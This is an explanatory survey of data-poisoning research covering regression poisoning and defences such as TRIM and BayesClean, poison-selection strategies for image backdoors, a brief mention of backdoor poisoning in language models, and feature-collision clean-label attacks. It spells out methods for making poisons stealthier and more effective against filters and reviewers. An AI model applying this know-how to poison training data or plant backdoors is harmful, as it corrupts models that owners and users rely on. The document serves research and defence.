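In regression, the label is a number, so an attacker can make it wrong by any amount, whereas a label in a two-class spam classifier is either right or wrong. A reviewer would probably notice a house recorded at ten times its value, but not one recorded at 10% above it. With squared loss, a residual ten times as large adds a hundred times as much to the loss, so the labels that influence the model most are also the easiest to spot.

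### TRIM and the warfarin doses

In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues made the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression. They adapted a gradient attack on classifiers so that the attacker adjusts each poisoned point's label along with its features. At its most effective, this attack caused 6.83 times the error of a direct adaptation of the classifier attack.

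One of the datasets records patients' doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. In attacks on LASSO, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, 20% poison changed the predicted dose by at least 139% for half of the patients and by at least 359% for a tenth of them. With 8% poison, the change for half of the patients was still at least 75%.

Jagielski and colleagues also proposed a defence, TRIM, which alternates between fitting a model and choosing the data to fit it to:

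1. The victim estimates the number of clean examples, $n$, picks $n$ training examples at random and fits a model to them.
2. The victim calculates the residual of every training example under that model and keeps the $n$ examples with the smallest.
3. The victim fits a new model to those examples and returns to step 2, stopping when the loss no longer falls.

Against the strongest attacks by Jagielski and colleagues, TRIM kept the error at most 1% above that of a model trained on clean data. Older methods, such as Huber regression, did much worse. Huber regression squares small residuals but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, which limits the influence of outliers. On house prices, the attack multiplied the error of one standard model by 60, and Huber regression raised it by a further factor of 3.28. The researchers attribute this to the poisoned points resembling clean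 data, since Huber regression was designed to handle outliers.

TRIM comes with a limited guarantee. Let $\epsilon$ be the number of poisons divided by the number of clean examples. If TRIM finds the best possible subset, its model's MSE on some share $1-\epsilon$ of the clean examples is at most $1/(1-\epsilon)$ times the clean model's training loss. At $\epsilon = 0.2$, the factor is 1.25. But TRIM may find a worse subset, and the guarantee doesn't cover the remaining clean examples. *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020) estimates that TRIM's worst-case running time is exponential, although Jagielski and colleagues' runs on house prices took 0.02 seconds on average.

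A more practical problem is that the victim has to supply TRIM with the number of poisons. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, poisoned three datasets at a rate of 4% and gave TRIM estimates from 0% to 10%. The error rose when the estimate was too low, because poisons stayed in the data, and when it was too high, because TRIM discarded clean examples that the model needed. Their own version of TRIM searches for a suitable estimate instead of assuming one.

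### One conspicuous poison or five ordinary ones

A small example shows what an attacker can gain by spreading the damage over more poisoned points. Suppose the clean data consists of five points at $(-1, 0)$ and five at $(1, 0)$, so the fitted line is flat. Because the points have only two $x$-values, the least-squares line passes through the average $y$-value at each.

Adding one poison at $(1, 3)$ raises the average height at $x = 1$ to $3/6 = 0.5$. Adding five poisons at $(1, 1)$ instead gives the same average, $5/10 = 0.5$. In both cases the line rises from 0 to 0.5 over a distance of 2, so its slope is 0.25.

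| | One poison at (1, 3) | Five poisons at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the training data | 9% | 33% |
| Slope of the fitted line | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Size of each poison's residual | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Size of the residual of each clean point at $x = 1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The single poison has by far the largest residual, and TRIM removes it if the victim sets it to keep ten points. The five poisons have the same residuals as the clean points beside them. Sever, the gradient-based filter that Diakonikolas and colleagues tested on Enron, can't separate them either. In linear regression, an example's gradient is its residual multiplied by its features. The single poison's Sever score is therefore 25 times that of a clean point at $x = 1$, while each of the five poisons scores the same as its clean neighbours. Huber regression doesn't help, because five upward pulls cancel five equal downward pulls.

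TRIM can even increase the damage from the five poisons. Suppose the victim correctly sets TRIM to keep ten points, but the random starting sample contains more poisons than clean points from $x = 1$. The first line then passes closer to the poisons, so TRIM keeps all five and discards the five clean points at $(1, 0)$. The next line fits the ten remaining points perfectly and has a slope of 0.5. Its MSE on the clean data is 0.5, compared with 0.125 for the model with no defence. TRIM's guarantee still holds, because it covers the fit to only half of the clean points here, and the line fits the five at $(-1, 0)$ exactly.

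### Scoring the risk of detection

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues express the attacker's choice as

$$\max_{D_p} \;\; \alpha\, L_{\text{val}}(\hat\theta) \;-\; (1-\alpha)\, R(D_p)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the model trained on the poisoned data, $L_{\text{val}}$ is its error on clean validation data, and $R$ is the detectability risk of the poisons $D_p$. At $\alpha = 1$ the attacker cares only about damage, and lower values put more weight on avoiding detection. The penalty is soft, so the attacker may accept a conspicuous poison if it does enough harm.

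The obvious measure of risk is a poison's distance from the line fitted to clean data. That distance is smallest on the line itself, where a poison does little harm, so the best positions tend to be either there or at the edge of the permitted range. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues wanted positions in between. They calculate $\sigma$, the residual standard deviation of the clean data, which measures its typical scatter around the line. They then draw two parallel lines, one $\sigma$ above the clean fit and one $\sigma$ below it, and define the risk as a product:

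$$R(D_p) = L(D_p, \text{upper line}) \times L(D_p, \text{lower line})$$

Each factor is half the poisons' mean squared distance from that line. For a single poison at height $h$ above the clean fit, the product works out as

$$R = \tfrac14\,(h^2 - \sigma^2)^2$$

This quantity is zero when the poison point lies on either line, rises slightly between them and rises steeply outside them. A poison point one standard deviation from the clean fit is about as far from it as a typical clean point, but still pulls the model in the attacker's chosen direction.

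In the small example, suppose the clean points at each position are scattered with $\sigma = 1$ but still average 0. The slopes don't change. The poison at $(1, 3)$ has a risk of $\tfrac14(9-1)^2 = 16$, and the five poisons at $(1, 1)$ have a risk of zero. The attacker therefore uses four extra poisons to lower the risk from 16 to zero.

### Putting damage and risk on one scale

Damage and risk can differ so much in size that $\alpha$ has almost no effect. In the example, moving one poison from height 1 to height 3 raises the validation loss by about 0.06 and the risk by 16. An attacker who compared these raw numbers would keep the poison near height 1 unless $\alpha$ was extremely close to 1.

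Carnerero-Cano and colleagues therefore normalise both terms. They divide the risk by its highest value when the attack runs with $\alpha = 1$. They optimise poisons in batches and divide the validation error by the model's error just before each batch. The second division is a heuristic, used because the largest error a batch could cause is hard to calculate.

The following table gives the attacker's best height for a single poison point at $x = 1$ in the example, if the height can be at most 3.

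| $\alpha$ | Best height, raw terms | Best height, normalised terms | Slope, normalised terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.06 | 2.24 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 1.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.09 |

If the terms are not normalised, the poison drops almost all the way to ordinary-looking values as soon as $\alpha$ falls below 1. Normalising them makes the change gradual. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulated dataset, where poisons without normalisation jumped from extreme outliers at $\alpha = 1$ to ordinary-looking points at $\alpha = 0.6$.

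### Defences that made the model worse

The experiments used four datasets: loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and household appliance energy use. Their training sets ranged from 253 examples for house prices to 9,868 for appliances. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attacked linear models on all four, and small neural networks with two hidden layers on the loan and heart disease data.

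Each attack started from copies of clean examples and adjusted their features and labels step by step. It estimated the gradients using the back-gradient approximation over a limited number of training steps. The poisons replaced clean examples in batches of about 7.5% of the training set, up to a total of 45%. The results are averages over ten random splits of the data.

To judge a defence, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues calculated its gain:

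$$\text{gain} = 100\% \times \frac{\text{error without the defence} - \text{error with the defence}}{\text{error without the defence}}$$

A negative gain means the victim would have done better without the defence. When TRIM keeps the five poisons in the small example, its gain is −300%.

They tested TRIM, Huber regression and Sever against attacks with $\alpha$ set to 1, 0.3 and 0.1. With no defence, the model's error was lower for smaller $\alpha$, as expected. The defences were unreliable even against attacks at $\alpha = 1$. Some helped only when the poison share was low, for example below 15%, and did harm above that. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the gain was negative for most defences. Huber regression did poorly at several settings on every dataset except the appliances dataset.

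Without a defence, neural networks had higher error than the linear models, and on the loan data the defences generally helped them less. Poisoning doesn't always harm flexible models more, however. Müller and colleagues found that an attack by Jagielski and colleagues, which places poisons at the extremes of the feature range, worked on linear models but failed on non-linear ones. Few clean examples lie at those extremes, so a flexible model can fit the poisons there without changing its predictions elsewhere.

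The negative gains are harder to interpret because the filters always rejected 40% of the training data, whatever the real share of poison. With 7.5% poison, even a filter that caught every poisoned example would also have discarded about 35% of the clean ones. Given Müller and colleagues' results with high estimates, this setting probably caused some of the harm. A real victim wouldn't know the right number, but would have little reason to choose 40% without signs of a large attack.

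The gain is also relative to the error without the defence, which is smaller for stealthy attacks. If a defence raises the error under a stealthy attack from 0.2 to 0.3, its gain is −50%. If it cuts the error under an aggressive attack from 1.0 to 0.8, its gain is 20%, but the model is still much less accurate than the one under the stealthy attack. A negative gain therefore means that the defence was a bad choice against that attack, but not that the stealthy attack did more damage than the aggressive one.

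In earlier work on regression, Diakonikolas and colleagues attacked a model that predicts the activity of candidate drugs, using poisons tuned to fool filters simpler than their own, Sever. Most of the simpler filters did worse than removing nothing, because they removed mainly good data, which gave the poisons more influence. With 10% poison, Sever's error was 1.42, compared with 1.23 on the clean data and 1.51 to 2.33 for the other methods.

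The setting of 40% can't explain every failure. In a simulated dataset where TRIM was given the exact number of poisons, it began to miss some when they made up about 24% of the data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that by then the model has moved so far towards the poisons that clean points have the larger errors. *Indiscriminate data poisoning against supervised learning* (Carnerero Cano, 2024) turns this idea into a measure called "poisonability", the number of poisons at which the average error of the clean points equals that of the poisons. In the small example without scatter, poisonability is between seven and eight poisons at $(1, 1)$, using squared error. Above that number, a filter that looks for large errors would tend to remove clean points.

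### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues proposed a defence, BayesClean, that doesn't need an estimate of the number of poisons. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which gives a range of plausible weights instead of a single best set. For an input $x$, the model returns a mean prediction $\mu_*$ and a predictive variance:

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{\hat\beta} + x^\top \Sigma\, x$$

The term $1/\hat\beta$ is the estimated noise in the labels. The other term is the model's uncertainty about its weights, which $\Sigma$ describes and which normally shrinks with more data. But if poisoned points contradict the clean data, no single line fits both well, so the noise estimate rises and increases the variance. BayesClean then accepts a wider range of labels, whereas a filter with a fixed quota keeps removing the same number of points.

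The victim accepts points close to the mean prediction, flags those further away and rejects the most distant. In the experiments the limits were 0.5 and 1.5 predictive standard deviations, and the victim rejected flagged points too. That is strict. If clean labels followed a bell curve around the prediction, only about 38% would lie within half a standard deviation. (The published formula compares $|y|$ with $|\mu_* + c\,\sigma_*|$, where $c$ is the limit, so it doesn't exactly describe a band around the prediction.)

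In the simulated dataset, BayesClean still filtered out the poisons at a share of 30%, beyond the point where TRIM failed. On the real datasets, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compared it with TRIM, Sever and two other defences:

- Proda fits models to many small random groups of examples, refits each to the examples it predicts best, and keeps the model with the lowest error.
- DUTI looks for the training examples that most affect the error on a small set of trusted data.

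BayesClean roughly matched the other defences against aggressive attacks with little poison. It did better than most of them once the poison share passed 20% to 30%, including against stealthy attacks. DUTI also did well, except on the Boston housing data, where it had only eight trusted examples. In the neural network tests, BayesClean was competitive in most cases, but negative gains were common and no defence was reliable.

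Like the other methods, a band around the prediction fails to separate poisons from clean points when both are equally far from the fitted line. In the small example, the five poisons and the five clean points at $x = 1$ are all 0.5 away from the line, so any symmetric band accepts or rejects all ten.

No attack in these tests was designed to beat BayesClean, but research on controlling machines and buildings suggests that such an attack might succeed. Russo (2023), in *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems*, showed that attacks chosen independently of the system's random noise increase the variance of the residuals. A victim who knows roughly how large the noise should be can test for this. But Russo also designed an attack that passes such tests while distorting the least-squares estimate.

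### What the attacker must know and control

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues assumed what they call a worst case, in which the attacker knows the training data, the features, the model and its objective, but not the defence. The attacker needs the clean data both to predict the damage and to place the two lines in the risk function. They also assumed that the victim scales the data using the mean and spread of the clean examples, so the poisons couldn't distort that step.

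Attackers may be able to succeed with less knowledge. When Jagielski and colleagues built their attacks on a substitute dataset, most worked about as well as the originals, though one caused less than half the error. Müller and colleagues tested an attacker who knew neither the model nor the training data. With 2% poison in a warfarin dataset, this attacker raised the typical error of the predicted dose by 29% and cut the number of patients with an acceptable dose by about 21%. However, the attack gave the poisoned points extreme labels, and Huber regression almost completely resisted it, with error rising only from 8.40 to 8.46. A stealthy attack needs more precise information about where the clean data lies, and neither study tested one with substitute data.

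The assumption about how much data the attacker controls is more demanding. Jagielski and colleagues noted that earlier research rarely considered poisoning more than 20% of the data, because attackers usually control only a small part of it. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that larger shares are realistic when the data comes from sensors. A company often buys its sensors from a few suppliers, so one vulnerability can expose many devices, and compromising each additional one takes the attacker almost no extra effort.

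That argument is much weaker for data from separate institutions. The warfarin dataset's 59 contributors each supplied an average of 1.7% of the data. One dishonest contributor could carry out Müller and colleagues' attack. About 14 average contributors would have to work together to reach the 24% at which TRIM began to fail in the simulation.

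## Choosing which images to poison

A backdoor in an image classifier may need only a handful of poisoned images. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Matters*, altered 20 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, including airplanes. After training, adding a small patch to test images from the other nine classes made the model classify 98% of them as airplanes. When they picked the 20 images at random instead, the figure was 81%.

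Most of these experiments use dirty-label poisons, which are images from other classes with the trigger added and the target class as their label. The recurring triggers are BadNets, which puts a small patch on the image, and Blended, which mixes a faint second picture into the whole image. To isolate the effect of selection, researchers vary only which images they poison and keep the trigger, target class, number of poisons and training procedure the same.

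Random choice wastes part of the budget, because some poisons teach the model little that it wouldn't learn from the others. The attacker then needs more poisons for the same effect, and each one adds to the risk of discovery. Suppose a reviewer inspects a random share $q$ of the training images and recognises any poison among them. The chance that the reviewer misses all $m$ poisons is about

$$(1-q)^m$$

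If the reviewer inspects 1% of the data, the chance of missing every poison is 0.7% with 500 poisons, 8% with 250 and 82% with 20. Reducing the number of poisons from 500 to 250 therefore gives the attacker little protection from this reviewer, but reducing it to 20 gives a lot.

### Forgetting events

To their knowledge, Xia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, were the first to reduce the number of poisons by choosing them carefully. They borrowed a measure from research on ordinary training. A network goes through its training data many times, and it may classify an example correctly at one point and wrongly later. For a poison $x'$ with the attacker's target label $t$, a forgetting event occurs between steps $s$ and $s+1$ if

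$$f_{\theta_s}(x') = t \quad \text{and} \quad f_{\theta_{s+1}}(x') \neq t$$

Each poison's score is its number of forgetting events over the whole of training.

In a test on CIFAR-10 with poisons equal to 5% of the clean data, about 66% of the poisons had no forgetting events, 17% had one, and another 17% had at least two. Xia and colleagues then removed poisons in different orders. Random removal reduced the attack's success rate from the start. When they removed the least-forgotten poisons first, the success rate hardly changed until 40% were gone. It fell somewhat between 40% and 60%, although none of the poisons removed in that range had a forgetting event, so the score doesn't fully measure how useful a poison is. The success rate fell quickly beyond 60%, when they began to remove forgettable poisons.

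An attacker might try to poison a very large number of images in a trial run and keep the ones the model forgets most often. This doesn't work well because the trigger is easy to learn. With more poisons in the trial, the model learns the trigger sooner, and the number of poisons it forgets more than once stays about the same. The filtering-and-updating strategy of Xia and colleagues tests small sets instead:

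1. The attacker fills a pool with randomly chosen poisons, as many as the budget allows.
2. The attacker trains a surrogate model on the clean data and the pool, and counts the forgetting events of each poison.
3. The attacker discards the poisons with the fewest events, usually half of the pool, and replaces them with new random ones.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3, ten times in the main experiments.

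Xia and colleagues' strategy needed 47% to 75% as many poisons as random selection to reach the same success rate when the surrogate had the same design and training settings as the victim's model. When the settings differed, it needed 41% to 91% as many. To account for the strategy's extra computation, they compared the best of three runs with the best of 30 random selections, which took about the same time.

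The strategy tended to pick images from classes similar to the target, such as automobiles when the target was "truck". But random images with the same mix of classes did no better than other random images, so Xia and colleagues attributed the gain to the individual images rather than to the class mix.

The best choice of images can also depend on the trigger. In a follow-up, *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2023) selected images using one trigger and then attacked with another. Images selected with a Hello Kitty picture also suited other triggers, but images selected with a picture of a rainbow-coloured tube did not. The researchers also tested attackers who could choose from only a quarter of CIFAR-10. Filtering and updating then achieved an average success rate of 89.7%, compared with 92.3% with access to all of the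 data and 87.1% for random selection.

### Overlapping poisons

A set of individually strong poisons can still be weak if they resemble each other. Li and colleagues found an example while testing a score that needs less computation, which measures how much adding the trigger changes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. They expected low-scoring images to make useful poisons, but the 500 with the lowest scores did worse than 500 random ones. When they instead drew 500 at random from the 5,000 lowest, the attack did better than with either random selection or the filtering-and-updating method. They concluded that the score was good at excluding weak poisons, but that taking only the lowest-scoring images had made the set too uniform.

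Backdoors in language models show a similar effect. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, kept the model, clean data, trigger and number of poisons fixed, and found success rates from 3% to 80% depending on which set they used. They break the success of a set $S$ into parts:

$$R(S) = c + \sum_{i \in S} a_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq S} b_{ij} + \cdots$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $a_i$ is what poison $i$ contributes on its own, and $b_{ij}$ is negative if poisons $i$ and $j$ overlap and positive if they reinforce each other. Suppose two near-identical poisons would each add 10 points to the success rate on their own, but $b_{ij} = -9$, so together they add 11. Replacing one of them with an unrelated poison worth 6 points would raise the total to 16. An attacker who ranks poisons by $a_i$ alone would choose the worse pair, even with perfect estimates of $a_i$.

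### Selection by coverage

Yang and colleagues avoid overlap by choosing images that together represent all the candidates. In CIFAR-10, the candidates are the 45,000 images outside the target class. There are more than $10^{74}$ ways to choose 20 of them, so the attacker needs a method that doesn't try every combination.

The attacker first passes every candidate through a publicly available image model, which has had no training on the victim's task. The model gives image $i$ a position $h_i$ in feature space, which the attacker scales to length one. The coverage error of a selected set $S$ from the candidates $C$ is

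$$\Delta(S) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{i \in C} \; \min_{s \in S} \lVert h_i - h_s \rVert^2$$

This is the average squared distance from each candidate to the nearest selected image.

In a simple example without the scaling, six candidates lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, and the attacker has a budget of two. If the attacker chooses 1 and 11, the squared distances are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1, and the coverage error is 0.67. With 0 and 1 instead, the squared distances are 0, 0, 1, 81, 100 and 121, and the error rises to 50.5 because neither chosen candidate is near the three on the right.

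To find a set with a low error, the attacker uses k-means, a standard algorithm that groups points into a chosen number of clusters so that each point lies close to the centre of its cluster. The attacker sets the number of clusters to the number of poisons the budget allows, then picks the image closest to each centre. In the example, the clusters are {0, 1, 2} and {10, 11, 12}, so the attacker picks 1 and 11.

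Yang and colleagues justify this by imagining that an attacker poisons every candidate at once. All those poisons would push the model's parameters in some average direction, and a good small set should push them in nearly the same direction. The researchers prove an upper bound on the difference between the two pushes. One part of the bound grows with the coverage error. The other grows when the clusters differ in size, because every poison counts equally in training even if one represents 5,000 candidates and another only 500. The proof covers only small changes to a given model and assumes that images close together in feature space have similar effects. When the researchers compared 11 ways of selecting images, the coverage error had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the part of the difference it was supposed to explain. The correlation for unequal cluster sizes was only 0.45.

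Choosing poisons only to spread them out works much less well than minimizing the coverage error. Suppose that each of the six positions in the example holds 100 candidates and that one more candidate sits alone at 30. Choosing 1 and 11 still gives the lowest coverage error. But an attacker who wanted to minimize the greatest distance from any candidate to its nearest poison would choose 30 and either 2 or 10, using half the budget on one outlier. On CIFAR-10, a selection method with that goal had an average success rate of about 51%, compared with 98% for k-means.

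### Results with very small budgets

Yang and colleagues tested coverage selection on three image collections with two triggers each. They compared it with random selection and five other methods, including filtering and updating. All figures are averages of five runs.

| Dataset and trigger | Poisons | Random | Best rival method | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 20 | 81.2% | 91.1% | 98.3% |
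| CIFAR-10, Blended | 20 | 87.3% | 93.7% | 96.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, BadNets | 150 | 83.8% | 91.1% | 93.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Blended | 100 | 93.3% | 94.4% | 98.2% |
| Imagenette, BadNets | 23 | 68.3% | 87.4% | 96.1% |
| Imagenette, Blended | 94 | 86.3% | 92.6% | 95.0% |

Coverage selection had an average success rate of 96.3%, which is 4.6 points above the strongest competing method in each setting and about 13 points above random selection. The models' accuracy on clean images changed by less than one percentage point. Because the attacker didn't have to train a surrogate, selection took only 21 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with almost an hour for filtering and updating.

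Further experiments with the BadNets trigger on CIFAR-10 tested which parts of the method mattered. Using random images with the same mix of classes lowered the attack's success rate by 11 points. Taking a random image from each cluster instead of the most central one lowered it by 7.4 points, so the clusters alone don't explain the result.

The victim's choices affected the attack, but none of the choices tested stopped it. The success rate was about 90% when the victim used a different type of network (a transformer), and 86% to 92% when the victim trained with another common optimisation method. Random selection was less consistent than coverage selection. With frogs as the target class, its success rate fell to about 45%, compared with about 89% for coverage selection.

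### What label review would catch

In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, each of the 20 poisons showed something other than an airplane but was labelled "airplane". A careful reviewer who looked at all 5,020 images with that label would find every poison. A spot check of 1% of the whole dataset would have an 18% chance of including at least one, and a check of 10% would have an 88% chance. The reviewer might still mistake a poison for an ordinary labelling error, unless they found several with the same patch.

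A nearest-neighbour check would probably do better than a spot check. The most central image of a cluster tends to lie among similar images with its original label, so a poisoned frog image labelled "airplane" would be surrounded by images labelled "frog". The victim could look for such mismatches with the same kind of public image model that the attacker used. If the check wrongly flagged 1% of clean images, a person would have to look through about 500 clean images to find the poisons. An attacker who expected this check could favour images whose neighbours have mixed labels, but would then have to accept a higher coverage error. Yang and colleagues leave clean-label attacks and a wider range of defences to future work.

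### Hard examples for clean-label attacks

In a clean-label backdoor attack, the attacker can put the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. A model can recognise an ordinary airplane by its shape, so it is unlikely to learn the trigger from that image. If the airplane looks unlike the others, the trigger may be the easiest clue to the label. Clean-label attackers therefore look for hard examples. Coverage selection takes typical ones, which makes sense when the attacker changes the labels, because even a typical frog is a hard example when it is labelled "airplane".

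Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Wicked Oddities*, studied an attacker who supplies a single class and knows nothing about the other classes or the victim's model. One supplier might, for instance, provide all the pictures of a plant that grows only in its region. This attacker also uses a public image model, and gives each image $x$ a score equal to its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours within the class:

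$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} d(x, x_i)$$

The distance $d$ is one minus the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The attacker poisons the images with the highest scores, which are the most isolated.

This selection raised the success rate of the BadNets trigger from 45% to 92% when 500 of CIFAR-10's 5,000 airplane images were poisoned. It raised the rate from 38% to 53% for Blended, and from 61% to 81% for SIG, a trigger made of faint stripes. Narcissus, a trigger optimised for clean-label attacks, succeeded 13% of the time with 25 poisoned images when they were easy, 56% when they were random and 90% when they were hard. The method helped much less on a dataset of traffic signs, where the BadNets success rate rose only from 6% to 11%.

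An attacker who can see the whole dataset has better ways to find hard images. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared several on CIFAR-10, using BadNets and 500 poisoned images. The success rate was 37% for random images, 53% for those with the highest loss and 72% for those with the most forgetting events. It reached 82% when the attacker also favoured images that the surrogate confused with many different classes.

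Hard examples also strengthen attacks on other kinds of data. According to *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026), an attack on a malware detector can improve if the attacker poisons the harmless files that most resemble malware. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025), Kirci and Gursoy trained a surrogate model and poisoned the texts for which it gave the correct label the lowest probability. Across 48 combinations of models, datasets and triggers, with 2% of the training texts poisoned, the average success rate rose from 42% with random selection to 68%. Choosing texts just above or just below the surrogate's decision threshold gave 55% and 53%, respectively.

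Failed training explains part of that gain. In six of the 48 combinations, random selection had a success rate of zero and the models' accuracy on clean texts was either 49.9% or exactly 86.0%, which suggests that the models gave every text the same label. Without those six, the averages would be 48% for random selection and 68% for the hardest texts, so most of the advantage remains.

### Whether selected poisons are harder to detect

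Poisoning fewer images helps the attacker evade a reviewer who inspects images at random. Choosing which images to poison can help or hurt the attacker against checks that look for unusual examples, because it can make each poisoned image more or less unusual.

He, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*, found that random selection has a disadvantage here for dirty-label attacks. Inside the backdoored model, most random poisons formed a cluster separate from the clean images of the target class, which is what detectors that inspect feature space look for. The images that had been most typical of their own class tended to end up furthest from the target class. He and colleagues therefore choose images on which a surrogate hesitates between the true class $y$ and the target $t$:

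$$\lvert p_y(x) - p_t(x) \rvert \le \epsilon$$

Here $p_y(x)$ and $p_t(x)$ are the probabilities that the surrogate assigns to the two classes. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, an image with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.45 would qualify, but one with 0.97 and 0.01 would not. Poisons made from borderline images lie closer to the target class, and He and colleagues report that this makes them significantly harder to identify, whichever trigger the attacker uses.

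This finding suggests a weakness in coverage selection. Because the method tends to pick central images, its poisons may end up far from the target class, although 20 poisons among 5,000 clean airplane images might be too few for a detector to recognise as a cluster.

Hard examples carry a different risk in clean-label attacks because they are outliers in their class even before the attacker modifies them. Nguyen and colleagues tested two feature-space filters against their attacks, with 10% of the target class poisoned. The table gives the share of poisons that each filter caught.

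| Trigger | Spectral Signature, random | Spectral Signature, hard | SPECTRE, random | SPECTRE, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 33% | 58% | 35% | 41% |
| Blended | 76% | 53% | 77% | 56% |
| SIG | 46% | 51% | 39% | 38% |

Selecting hard images made BadNets poisons easier to catch and Blended poisons harder to catch, and made little difference for SIG. Both filters also discarded about half of the clean images, and discarding half of all images at random would have caught about half of the poisons. The filters clearly beat that rate only against Blended poisons made from randomly chosen images. A third filter, Activation Clustering, caught no poisons in any of these tests.

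Selecting images may help the attacker even where it makes the poisons easier to catch. Catching 58% of 500 hard BadNets poisons leaves 210, while catching 33% of 500 random ones leaves about 336. In the tests without a filter, 250 hard poisons had a success rate of 86%, compared with 45% for 500 random ones. The 210 remaining hard poisons could therefore do more damage than the 336 random ones, provided the filter didn't remove the strongest.

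Wu and colleagues measured attack success after filtering, with 3% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. Activation Clustering reduced the success rate of BadNets from 18.8% to 18.0% when the attacker chose images at random, and from 52.9% to 36.3% when the attacker selected them by forgetting events. The filter weakened the selected attack more, but that attack still succeeded about twice as often as the random one.

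An attacker can also choose images that hide the trigger from people. Wu and colleagues looked for images that already resembled the trigger in the spot where it would be placed, such as pictures with a dark area that would conceal a black patch. With 1% of the data poisoned, choosing images only for concealment barely changed the BadNets success rate, from 20% to 21%. Choosing hard images raised it to 70%, and choosing the best-concealed of the hard images gave 67%, so adding concealment reduced the success rate only slightly.

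A victim can use the attacker's selection rule too. The isolation score of Nguyen and colleagues needs only the images of one class and a public image model, and it closely resembles the nearest-neighbour filter for spam. A victim could rank the airplanes by this score and examine the 500 most isolated by hand. If the trigger hardly changed the ranking, this tenth of the class would contain nearly all the poisons. Manual review would work best against a visible patch. It is also safer than deleting the images automatically, because unusual clean images can be useful for training. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which a model lost very little accuracy when 20% to 30% of its training images were removed, as long as the hard ones stayed.

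## Correctly labelled images that cause one chosen error

An attacker who can't change any labels can still cause a chosen error by altering an image's pixels. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) added one slightly altered photograph to a training set of 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish. The photograph looked normal and had the right label, but after training the model misclassified one test image they had chosen in advance. They repeated the attack for each of 1,099 test images, and it worked every time.

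In these attacks, the attacker picks a target image, which they can't alter, and a base class, the wrong answer they want for it. They alter images from the base class. If the target is a fish and the base class is "dog", every poison is a picture of a dog with the label "dog", so reviewers who check the labels find nothing wrong. Reviewers also tend to miss the altered pixels. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected poisons from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of those with altered features and correct labels.

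### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues' method is called feature collision. Starting from a base image $x_b$ and a target image $x_t$, the attacker looks for the poison

$$x_p = \arg\min_x \; \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_t) \rVert^2 + \beta\, \lVert x - x_b \rVert^2$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the network's representation of $x$ just before its final layer. The first term is small when the poison is close to the target in feature space, the second is small when the poison still looks like the base image, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. The attacker alternates between changing the pixels slightly to reduce the first term and blending the result back towards the base image.

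Both terms can be small at once because a feature combines many pixels. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values, each between 0 and 255. Suppose a feature adds half of these values and subtracts the other half. An attacker who raises every added value by 8 and lowers every subtracted value by 8 increases the feature by 24,576. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 440.

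In the dog and fish experiment, the victim used transfer learning, keeping a finished network as a fixed feature extractor and training only a new final layer. That layer learns to label the poison "dog", and because the target has almost the same features, it labels the target "dog" too. Adding the poison rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average, and the model misclassified the target with a median confidence of 99.6%. Its overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. The attack still succeeded every time even when no colour value could change by more than 2.

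The success rate was perfect partly because the final layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and was trained on only 1,801 examples, so it could fit all of them, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues note that attacks on transfer learning won't generally reach 100%.

A poison that collides with the target in one network's feature space may not do so in another's. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) introduced Convex Polytope, an attack designed to work on unfamiliar networks. It arranges several poisons so that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs. If a linear final layer puts every poison on the "dog" side of its boundary, it must put the target there too, because its score for the target is the same weighted average of its scores for the poisons. A later attack, Bullseye Polytope, arranges the poisons so that the target lies closer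 to their centre.

A victim can look for signs of feature collision, because a poisoned frog image that collides with an airplane has airplanes as its neighbours in feature space. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) proposed catching such poisons with a nearest-neighbour check.

### When the whole network retrains

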